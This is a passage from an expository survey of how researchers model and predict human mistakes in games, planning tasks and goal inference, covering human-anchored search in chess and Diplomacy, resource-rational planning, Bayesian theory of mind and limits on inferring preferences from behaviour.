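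Even without search, the imitation network's score rose to 19.7 when it always took its top choice. This was a larger improvement than search at λ = 10 gave. As in chess, taking the most common choice removes many occasional mistakes.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a later Hanabi system that used the human anchor in training as well as in play. In two large experiments with human partners, the system did better than an agent trained only to be the best partner for an imitation network. Building the anchor requires a great deal of human data.

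### Modelling a mixture of players

Using a single λ means modelling every player as equally attached to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range of values. Its agent, Diplodocus, models each player as having a λ drawn at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, where a higher value means sticking more closely to human habits. Except on the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves using the lowest of these values, so it plays close to the best response to opponents it models as human-like.

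Bakhtin and colleagues also kept the anchor while Diplodocus trained against copies of itself. Without an anchor, an agent trained this way drifts away from human play, even if it starts as a network that imitates people. With the anchor, Diplodocus became much stronger and still predicted people's moves with high accuracy. It also learned to estimate the value of positions by assuming that the players would continue in a human-like way but blunder less than an imitation network does.

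Programs played 200 games against 62 people in a tournament. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third by rating among players with at least five games. The person ranked second had an average score of 25%. These margins are too small to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

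The comparison between programs is more relevant to predicting errors. An agent trained to exploit the imitation network averaged 23%, and DORA, which had learned without human data, averaged 13%. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus beat the exploiting agent partly because people play terrible moves less often than an imitation network does. Diplodocus's lead over that agent was within the margin of error in the human tournament but clear in games against other programs, where Diplodocus scored 28 to 29% and the exploiting agent scored 18%. Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, applied human-anchored planning to the full game, in which players negotiate by message.

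### Searching more when people think longer

The models described so far use the same amount of search for every position. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) argue that the amount should vary, and that this variation explains errors that random noise can't. For example, someone in a maze might head for the better of two exits when the route to it is easy to find, but settle for the worse one when that route is hard to find. The noisy-rational formula predicts the same choice in both cases because the values of the exits have not changed.

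Their model estimates from a player's moves how long the player searches before acting. Across mazes, descriptions of colours and human chess games, it predicted behaviour at least as well as noisy-rational models, and its estimates of search length correlated with skill. Its advantage was clearest in the mazes, where it predicted 44% of actions, against 20% for the noisy-rational model. But the maze agents were simulated to search exactly as the model assumes, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover a search limit when one exists.

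In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained a chess program called Allie on 91 million blitz games, written as sequences of moves, the way a language model processes text. Allie predicts the next move, the number of seconds the player will take and the result of the game. It sets the number of search rollouts in proportion to the predicted seconds, averaging 50 per move.

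Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The predictions tended to be too short. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because most blitz moves take under five seconds, which makes a low guess safer.

To test Allie's strength, the researchers had four versions of it, along with the original Maia networks, play a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between Allie's performance in each band and the opponents' average rating.

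| Version of Allie | Human moves matched | Average skill gap | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 points | 2136 |
| Same search for every move | 55.9% | 80 points | 2318 |
| Search proportional to predicted thinking time | 55.9% | 49 points | 2528 |

Search barely improved Allie's overall predictions of moves, and it helped only for players rated about 2300 and above. But it closed most of the gap in strength, which was widest against experts. A few extra mistakes per game hardly affect the share of moves matched but can decide the result. Always playing the top choice did not work as well as search. When set to imitate a 2500-rated player, a version that did this performed at only 2260 against opponents of that rating. Against opponents rated 1100, it performed at 1799, far too strong for them.

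Distributing Allie's search by human thinking time made it stronger, but it predicted human moves no more accurately than when every move got an equal share. People pause over difficult positions, where any program gains from searching more, so the gain in strength does not mean that people spend their extra seconds doing what Allie does.

People who played Allie often complained that it thought for too long when there was only one reasonable move. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) traces this kind of error to predicting thinking time from the position alone. The move a player chooses gives more information about how long they thought, and without it, the prediction has to average over all the moves they might have chosen.

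Time pressure also changes how badly people play, in a way that no fixed amount of search would capture. When players were nearly out of time, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average. A model given the clock as input predicted 1.3 seconds, while one without it predicted 3.1. The model without the clock also played too well in these positions, losing 14.9 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) less per move than people did. With the clock, the difference shrank to 1.4.

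### Better predictions without search

Maia-3 predicts human moves more accurately than Allie, even though it does no search. Monroe and colleagues found that its advantage grows with the players' rating, although search should matter most for strong players. Improving the network has therefore improved predictions more than adding search to an existing network. Search might still improve Maia-3's predictions, as it did the original Maia's.

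Explicit look-ahead seems to matter most for reproducing the strength of good players. Predicting a typical move usually requires knowing which moves look natural to people at that level, and a network can learn this from examples. Search also helps better networks less. It made the original Maia more than a percentage point more accurate at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players, but it helped Allie only for players rated about 2300 or higher. This may be because a larger network, trained on more games, already captures much of what a short search would find.

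A network that runs no search may still look ahead in its internal calculations. Monroe and colleagues trained a network without search to imitate Leela, and it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles with a single pass per puzzle. They also cite evidence of learned look-ahead inside an earlier Leela network. So Maia-3's success without a search procedure does not show whether it predicts people by recognising patterns, by working out what happens next, or both.

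## Four-in-a-row and route planning: errors as the result of limited computation

Looking further ahead would prevent many of the mistakes described so far, but it takes time and effort, and at some point the benefit is no longer worth them. The search models in the previous section estimate the amount of search from people's moves or tie it to predicted thinking time. They don't explain why a player stops searching at one point and not another.

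Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the idea that people stop thinking roughly when they should. A resource-rational agent uses the strategy that maximises the expected reward from its actions minus a penalty for the thinking behind them. The standard comes from AI research, where a program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. To apply it to people, a modeller lists the mental operations available to them, assigns each a penalty, and works out the best way to use them. Some systematic errors then occur because the agent stops thinking before it would have noticed the mistake.

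### When another step of thinking is worth its cost

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice. Suppose a player knows that move A wins 60% of the time and estimates move B at 55%. One more step of look-ahead would show that B is really worth either 0.85, with probability 0.25, or 0.45, with probability 0.75. Without looking, the player chooses A and gets 0.60. After looking, the player chooses B in the good case and A in the bad one, which gives

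0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6625

The step is therefore worth 0.0625, and a resource-rational player takes it only if the penalty for doing so is smaller. If the penalty is 0.10, the player stops and plays A. In a quarter of such positions B is much better, and the player misses it every time. A noisy-rational model given the true values would assign B at least as high a probability as A in those positions.

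If looking could only show that B is worth 0.58 or 0.52, the step would be worth nothing, because the player would choose A either way. Two steps can also be worth taking together when neither is worth taking alone, so an exact calculation has to cover whole sequences of steps.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, estimated the value of planning in real chess positions. They compared the move Stockfish prefers at depth 1, which represents a choice made without planning, with the best move it finds by depth 15. The value of computation is the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as estimated by the deeper search. It was zero in one common position and about 0.15 in another. In the invented position from the first section it would be 0.40, because looking one move ahead favours move C, which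 has a 0.20 chance of winning, over move A, which has a 0.60 chance.

This measure uses hindsight, because a player who has not looked ahead can only guess what looking ahead would reveal. The players seem to have guessed fairly well. Across about 25,000 moves, they thought longer in the position where thinking helped, and longer time limits led to better moves only in that position. Two positions are too few to show how closely people generally match their effort to its value.

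### A process model of four-in-a-row

Chess involves so many patterns that researchers have struggled to write down the steps a player takes. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to search, but only a few patterns matter. Their model chooses a move as follows:

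1. With a small probability it lapses and plays at random.
2. Otherwise, it randomly drops some patterns, each at a particular place on the board, and ignores them for the rest of the move.
3. It scores a position by adding up the remaining patterns, each with its own weight, and subtracting the opponent's. The patterns are pieces near the centre, two in a row with or without a gap, three in a row and four in a row. It also adds some random noise.
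4. It extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, a method called best-first search. It scores the new positions and prunes any move that falls too far below the best one, which means that it never considers that move again.
5. After each round of search it stops with a fixed probability, and plays the move that now has the highest value.

These steps can produce specific blunders. If the model drops the four-in-a-row pattern at the place where it could complete a line, the winning move's score doesn't count the win, and the model may prune that move and play elsewhere.

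Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters separately to each person. No simple formula gives the probability of a move, so they ran the model repeatedly and compared its moves with the person's. They fitted the model on four-fifths of each person's moves and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set.

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested 22 alternative versions and found that pattern scores, tree search and overlooked patterns were all essential. Without overlooked patterns, the model could not account for people who failed to complete a row of four or to block an opponent's. Eye tracking suggests that players overlooked these moves instead of misjudging them, because in most of the positions examined, the player never looked at the square that a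 version without overlooked patterns rated best. When 30 people who knew the game tried to tell clips of the model's play from clips of human play, they were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model limits computation but does not optimise it, because it stops searching at random. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The best-fitting versions look four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, which is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. When the researchers added a rule to stop once the choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, but they could not determine from the players' moves alone how strict the rule should be. Comparisons between players are more reliable than the absolute depth estimates, since stronger players searched deeper under every version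 of the model that allowed the comparison.

### Practice and time pressure

Thirty people played four-in-a-row against computer opponents over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not become better at weighing the patterns, perhaps because they weighed them about right from the start. They planned roughly a quarter of a move deeper with each session, even though they played slightly faster. With practice, 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game also planned deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. These users initially weighed the patterns less accurately than the laboratory players, and they improved at this too.

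A second group of 30 played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned deeper when they had more time, as a model of limited computation would predict, but they did not play better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use their time optimally, since a player can always ignore extra seconds. The model does not explain why more time should lead to more oversights.

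### How much the model missed

A score of about 41% could mean that the model is poor or that people are hard to predict. To find out which, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on 10.9 million games played by 1.2 million people on the mobile app (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023). They tried 25 networks, making them larger until the predictions stopped improving, and used the best one to estimate how predictable the players were.

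The network matched 41.7% of moves, with a cross-entropy of 1.87 nats. The process model matched 34.9%, with a cross-entropy of 2.17 nats. It probably did worse here than in the laboratory because it used the same parameter values for every user. Guessing evenly among 30 free squares would give a cross-entropy of 3.40 nats. Against this rough baseline, the process model achieved about four-fifths of the network's improvement over guessing, with only ten adjustable parameters.

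Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma then looked at the positions where the two predictors disagreed most and tried three repairs:

- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, although it brings no advantage. Allowing for this habit helped slightly.
- The model often missed an opponent's immediate threat, because attractive attacking moves elsewhere caused it to prune the defence. People did not systematically make this mistake. Giving such threats their own weight produced the largest gain.
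- People sometimes build or block rows that have no room left to reach four. Adding these rows to the scoring did not improve the predictions further.

The best version improved on the original by about 0.03 nats, a tenth of the gap between the process model and the network, so most of what the process model missed remains unexplained. The second repair also shows that limiting a model's search can produce a systematic error that people do not make.

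The moves that the process model predicted worst included missed wins and apparently random choices, and the network often predicted these badly too. From the board alone, one can predict that players will sometimes overlook a win, but often not when. This fits the process model, which drops patterns at random. More information might make some of these mistakes predictable, because the network was given neither the player's identity nor their earlier moves, and earlier moves improved predictions in chess.

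### Planning in the open

Many searches can lead to the same move, so moves alone give weak evidence about planning. Some experiments instead make people click to reveal the information they need. In one, 95 people guided a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web, collecting points at each stop. Each stop was equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, but its value stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and waited three seconds. The clicks record which possibilities a person considered, in what order, and when they stopped looking.

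Because the experimenters set the rewards, they could calculate the best clicking strategy for any assumed cost per click. Participants earned 0.92 points per round less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. To predict individual clicks, the experimenters reused the noisy-rational formula with computations in place of actions:

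P(c) ∝ exp(β · Q(c))

Here Q(c) is the expected reward from making click c and continuing to think optimally, minus the cost of all the clicks. This is still goal-based prediction, but instead of assuming that people choose the best route, the predictor assumes that they tend to choose the best thing to think about next.

This model of optimal thinking best predicted the behaviour of 45 of the 95 participants. A simpler rule, which explores whichever route looks best so far and has various criteria for stopping, best predicted another 41, and other models best predicted the remaining nine. The simpler rule earns almost as much as the optimal strategy in this task, so the two are hard to tell apart.

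Changing the rewards made it easier to distinguish the optimal model from the simple rules. When the largest gains and losses were at the start of each route, people tended to check the first stop on several routes. When they were at the end, people tended to follow one route all the way. Each strategy was close to optimal where people used it and poor elsewhere. The optimal model predicted this switch, which no single simple rule did. In seven of eight versions of the task, it also predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of simple rules did.

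The model also made a systematic error. When people could click anywhere, and near and distant stops had the same range of values, it predicted no preference between starting near and starting one step further on, but people strongly preferred to start near and work forwards. They clicked a stop next to the start, or directly after one they had already revealed, 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy. Adding a term for this habit improved the predictions considerably. In a version of the task about planning a road trip, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour best with the added term, but without it a simple rule did better.

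The noisy-rational formula assigns the same probability to two equally valuable computations, so the modeller has to add people's mental habits separately, as with the anchor policy in chess and Diplomacy.

Finding the optimal strategy is also much harder than the task itself. The web has only eight routes, but over four billion possible patterns of hidden and revealed values. Participants surely can't calculate the best click for each pattern as a computer can, and how they come so close to the optimal strategy is an open question. The optimal model can therefore predict what people will consider without reproducing how they decide what to consider.

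### Estimating a budget from behaviour

Outside such experiments, an observer usually sees only what people do. To estimate how long people thought, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, whose maze experiment appeared in the previous section, assume that the agent reasons with a procedure that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The probability of an action is then an average over possible stopping points:

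P(a) = Σ P(k) · P(a | k)

where k is the number of steps the agent takes. Running the procedure once, up to the largest k, gives the predictions for all the smaller ones along the way, which keeps the calculation cheap.

Suppose half of all players look one move ahead and fall for a certain kind of trap 55% of the time, while the other half look further and fall for it 5% of the time. The chance that an unknown player falls for the trap is then 30%. After seeing a player fall for it once, an observer should raise their estimate of the chance that the player looks only one move ahead from 50% to about 92%, and of the chance that the player falls for the next such trap from 30% to about 51%.

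With real people, the gains in accuracy were small. In chess, a network that imitated human moves was 42.1% accurate. Adding the same amount of search for every player raised this to 43.6%, and fitting a separate range of search budgets to each rating group raised it to 44.2%. Varying how closely the search kept to human habits, instead of how long it ran, gave 43.8%. As one would expect, the estimated budgets grew with the player's skill, the opponent's rating and the time available.

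Jacob, Gupta and Andreas also studied a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. Each step of computation is one pass of reasoning about how the partner will understand a word. The weakest pairs fitted a model with no such reasoning, and stronger pairs fitted a mixture of models with and without it. The estimated budgets described these differences between people better than they improved predictions. Adding budgets grouped by skill raised accuracy in identifying the intended colour only from 83.3% to 84.0%, while budgets grouped by the difficulty of the round lowered it to 82.7%.

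### Whether limited computation can explain any error

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They want to narrow the choice by assuming that people use their limited resources optimally. The obvious objection is that this narrows nothing until the modeller has fixed the resources. If a player neglects a step of look-ahead worth 0.40, the modeller can always conclude that the effort of taking it outweighed the 0.40. The modeller also chooses what counts as a step. In one of the tasks above it was a move through a maze, and in another it was a round of reasoning about a partner. A model that sets the effort separately for each error could fit any record of mistakes, as could one that sets the noise separately for each option.

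The natural reply is to fix the mental operations and the effort each requires in one task, then test them in another. Van Opheusden and colleagues came close to doing this. They fitted their model to 40 people's games against a computer, then used the fitted parameters to predict the same people's responses in two other tasks. The model correctly predicted 58.6% of choices between two moves, where guessing would score 50%, and its evaluations of positions correlated with people's at 0.38. It also predicted people better than an ideal player that always made an objectively correct choice and broke ties at random. The researchers had picked difficult positions, so the modest scores are not surprising. But all three tasks used the same game, and the model does not assume that people think optimally, so the result supports a transferable process model more than resource-rationality.

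A fixed budget may not transfer to problems of a different difficulty. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans, before they backtracked, with those of planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. In each group of problems, the best match was the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them. A budget estimated from easy problems would therefore underestimate how far ahead people plan on hard ones. To predict the change, a modeller needs an account of how people set their budgets, which resource-rational analysis is meant to supply.

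A good strategy sometimes seems to explain a specific blind spot. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* asked people to find winning moves late in games like four-in-a-row, trying out moves on a practice board first. People concentrated on the winning sequences that their own last move had opened up. This shortcut makes them overlook the opponent's winning moves, but it outperformed other strategies in those endgames.

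The players on the mobile app, however, did not systematically miss an opponent's immediate threats. The two results may be compatible, because people asked to find a win have less reason to look for threats than people playing a whole game. But that explanation was proposed after the results were known. A real test would measure how much effort it takes to check for threats in one task and use that to predict how often people miss them in the other.

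## Watching someone fail: false beliefs and limited computation as rival causes

A woman sets out at 2:40 for a café that closes at three. The walk takes half an hour, so she finds the door locked. She may have thought the café stayed open until five, in which case she planned sensibly from a false belief. Or she may have known both the closing time and the length of the walk, but failed to work out from these true beliefs that she would arrive too late.

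Under either explanation she wanted coffee and took the same route, but whether she will repeat the mistake depends on which one is right. This problem mostly doesn't arise in chess and four-in-a-row, because both players can see the whole board and their errors come from what they overlook or fail to work out. In other settings, people also act on false beliefs.

### Working backwards from actions

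Theory of mind is the ability to infer other people's goals and beliefs. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a colleague walking towards the office kitchen with a mug. An onlooker concludes that she wants coffee and that she thinks there is some in the kitchen, even if the onlooker knows it has just run out.

Bayesian theory of mind, a framework developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, turns this into a calculation. It starts with a model that predicts what an agent would do with a given goal and beliefs, then reverses it with Bayes' rule:

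P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs) · P(goal, beliefs)

Suppose the colleague wants coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise wants to wash her mug, and is equally likely to believe that the kitchen has coffee or that it has none. She heads for the kitchen with probability 0.9 if she wants to wash the mug, 0.9 if she wants coffee and thinks there is some, and 0.1 if she wants coffee and thinks there is none. If we then see her head for the kitchen, the probabilities of these three explanations are 31%, 62% and 7%. If she wants coffee, the probability that she believes there is some has risen from 50% to 90%.

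*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a belief as a set of probabilities for where each object might be. An agent in such a model can look in the wrong place because its belief is false, even if it pursues its goal perfectly well. But if the model also assumes that agents plan fully, it has to treat as noise every error that a false belief cannot explain.

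### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines false beliefs with a second systematic error, hyperbolic discounting. The agents divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of their impatience, so their preferences can reverse as a reward comes close. An agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

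On a small map of restaurants, a naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. If there is a closed noodle shop on the longer route, though, the agent may have gone that way because it wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the route.

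The researchers then asked people to explain the same routes. One group of 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's top three explanations were the same as this second group's.

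In a third experiment, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program inferred a 59% probability that the agent really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

### Planning a little at a time

The agents in that study have biased preferences and false beliefs, but they still think their plans through to the end. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models agents that, like the short-sighted maze agent in the first section, plan a little, act and then plan again. Each search for a plan stops at a random limit.

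To infer the goal, the observer simulates many such agents, each with a guessed goal and a partial plan. As the real agent moves, the observer gives less weight to simulated agents whose plans no longer fit those moves and extends the plans of the others. This saves computation because the observer never has to find the complete solution for every possible goal.

The noisy-rational and planning observers draw different conclusions when an agent turns back. In one maze, the agent has to collect keys to reach one of three gems. It picks up one key, walks on, and then goes back for another that it also needs. The noisy-rational observer assigns a fair probability to an agent undoing its last few steps, so it continues to favour the wrong gem. The planning observer takes the return as evidence that the first plan was too short, and switches to the right gem. Across ten routes, the planning observer's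 inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational observer, though only eight people took part.

The planning observer found the goal sooner but was not always more accurate later in the route. A quarter of the way through a route in this maze, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, against 44% for a noisy-rational observer that had seen the routes in advance. Three-quarters of the way through, the figures were 74% and 80%. The test favoured the planning observer, because the same planning model had generated the imperfect routes. But the planning observer also scored 79% on routes taken by five real people, so it did not need its model to match the route-taker's planning exactly.

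Alanqary and colleagues built on this model and added two more kinds of mistake. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when it wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but spells "paer". It may also slip and do something other than what it planned.

They showed people animations of agents making these mistakes, pausing the animations to ask which goal was most likely. After exclusions, 18 people judged 16 sequences in the maze and 27 people judged ten sequences each in the block task. Participants earned more for giving the true goal a higher probability. The full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the block task. The correlations were lower for a noisy-rational model, which plans optimally and errs only in its actions.

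In one maze sequence, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, leaving the gem out of reach. People were confident that it wanted the red gem. The noisy-rational model assigned increasing probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. When an agent spelled "paer", the same model rated "reap" as a more likely goal than "pear", which takes more moves to reach from "paer".

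The noisy-rational model did slightly better than the full model on slips in the maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agents had to undo only one or two moves, and such small corrections are easy to mistake for noise. A detailed model of errors therefore helps most when a mistake has lasting consequences.

People were better at inferring the goal despite the mistakes than at identifying the mistakes themselves. Asked afterwards, 81% noticed that something had gone wrong in the maze and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. An onlooker can apparently work out what someone wants without knowing why they failed, but knowing the goal is not enough to predict whether they will fail again.

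The researchers had also scripted the agents' mistakes, so these correlations show how people interpret errors and only indirectly how they make them. Pöppel and Kopp instead tested models on the moves of people steering through mazes. They varied whether participants knew the correct exit and how much of the maze participants could see. Switching between simple models, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, predicted people's moves better than a single model covering every possible belief, and needed less computation.

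### What happens after a correction

If the woman failed because of a false belief about when the café closes, telling her the closing time corrects it. If she already knew the time, telling her should make much less difference. She would be helped more by extra time to plan or by an easier problem, such as a café next door.

Her response to being told is therefore evidence about the cause. Suppose she would repeat the mistake with probability 0.05 if a false belief had caused it, and with probability 0.6 if she had failed to think it through. One repeat multiplies the odds of limited computation by 0.6/0.05, or 12. If the two causes seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of limited computation rises to 92%, and the probability that she makes the mistake again the next time rises from 33% to 56%. If she gets it right, the odds of a false belief increase by a factor of only 0.95/0.4,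 or about 2.4, because she would get it right 40% of the time even without thinking it through.

The test works only if the message corrects the belief without doing the reasoning for her. If we told her that she would not arrive before closing time, she would stop in either case, so we could not infer the cause from her reaction.

*SecondChance* (2026) compared three kinds of help for AI agents whose tasks already contained an error. On one benchmark, the agents corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 after a notice that something was wrong, 14 after learning which step was wrong, and 54 after receiving a plan for repairing it. Two other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The agents could already read the record containing the error, so most of them seem to have lacked the reasoning needed to use it, although a plan also supplies some information. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol improved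 with each kind of help, correcting 24% of errors without any, 29% after the notice, 37% after learning which step was wrong, and 42% after receiving a plan.

The two causes can also combine. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who gradually forget what they have seen and so end up with false beliefs. An assistant estimates how limited the person's memory is and decides when a reminder is worth giving. Correcting such a person would help at first, but they might repeat the mistake weeks later. To tell forgetting from poor planning, an observer would need to know how long after the correction the mistake recurred.

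Other recent work focuses on which belief is false. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user thinks a Python package is missing, but it is installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. A good assistant would switch environments instead of doing exactly what the user asks. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches a man who is wrong about where an apple is. It stays silent until the mistake stops him from finding the apple, then fetches it from the refrigerator. The robot has to detect the false belief and predict when it will lead to failure.

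### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

All of these inferences assume something about how people get from goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's false beliefs, biases and shortcuts. Together these produce the person's policy, π = p(R), which is all that an observer can learn from behaviour.

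For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. Suppose the woman walks to the café every afternoon, whether or not she has left in time. At least five accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Sensibly, but she believes the café closes at five |
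| Coffee | She knows when the café closes but ignores the walking time |
| To avoid coffee | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, and ignores the walking time |
| Nothing at all | She walks to the café whatever she wants |
| To walk to the café, open or not | Perfectly |

Only the first two seem reasonable. One might hope to rule out the others by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

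1. Any account that fits can be used to generate the person's whole policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The last two accounts in the table need little more than that program. One adds a goal of zero, and the other adds a rule that rewards whatever the policy does. Both are therefore about as simple as an account can be.
3. A reasonable account also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. The policy does not contain this information, so the program has to be longer.

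A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the empty accounts. It also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, because the third account is the second with two minus signs added.

The first two steps hold for any programming language in which these conversions are short. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

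The theorem limits what an observer can learn about a person's goals more than it limits the prediction of mistakes. It assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including after being told the closing time. The observer could therefore predict every mistake and still not know what the person wanted. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model might predict the smoking well but be wrong about what the smoker values.

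Real observers see only some situations, and explanations of an agent's behaviour that agree on those can disagree about new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this happens even when an agent is competent and its goal is known. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and an observer wants to predict which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%, while under the other the rates are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system relies on, so cannot predict its choice. In other cases, the paper's method can at least rule out some choices.

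### Assumptions, experiments and evidence beyond choices

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. The Bayesian models described above build in such assumptions. They are limited to a short list of plausible goals, which never includes the woman wanting to avoid coffee, and they assume that an agent at least tries to reach its goals.

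Alanqary and colleagues' model closely matches human judgments, which suggests that its assumptions resemble people's own but does not show that those assumptions are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

Experiments that change the person's situation can help, but they also need assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a proof that observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards, up to a constant. Without the assumption of rationality, the reversed account, in which the person pursues the opposite of what she wants, still fits in every environment. If the woman stops going after hearing the closing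 time, she may have wanted coffee and held a false belief, or she may have held the same false belief but wanted to avoid coffee and acted against that want.

An observer who assumes that the goal stays the same can use experiments to separate the causes. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot then directs their attention to features they may have neglected, and they demonstrate the task again. The learning method assumes that their goal has not changed, so it can attribute differences between the two rounds to attention. It has a separate rationality parameter for each feature in each round, whereas the noisy-rational formula has a single β.

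Rawat and Rust discuss research by Axel Anderson, Rust and others on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win. This assumption let the researchers estimate what servers believed about their chances of winning with each direction of serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. But models of this type usually assume that people choose optimally given their beliefs, so a failure to think something through may appear as a false belief. Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on distinguishing an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

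Evidence about how a person reached a decision can distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but examining her reasoning would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

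Such evidence needs interpreting too. In a computer program, a variable named after the cards might track something else, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain. Eye movements are easier to interpret, and they helped researchers separate oversights from misjudgments in four-in-a-row.

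## School subtraction: wrong answers produced by faulty procedures

A wrong answer in written arithmetic can show how a pupil reached it. The correct answer to 503 − 278 is 225. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column works out 8 − 3, 7 − 0 and 5 − 2, and writes 375. Another pupil sees that 3 is too small to subtract 8 from and borrows, which means adding ten to this column and taking one from the next column to the left. That column holds a zero, which the pupil changes to 9 without taking one from the hundreds, giving 325.

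Both pupils want the right answer, but we can't predict 375 or 325 from that goal alone. If the pupils value only the right answer, a noisy-rational model makes all wrong answers equally likely. If they also value close answers, the model makes 224 a more likely mistake than 375 or 325.

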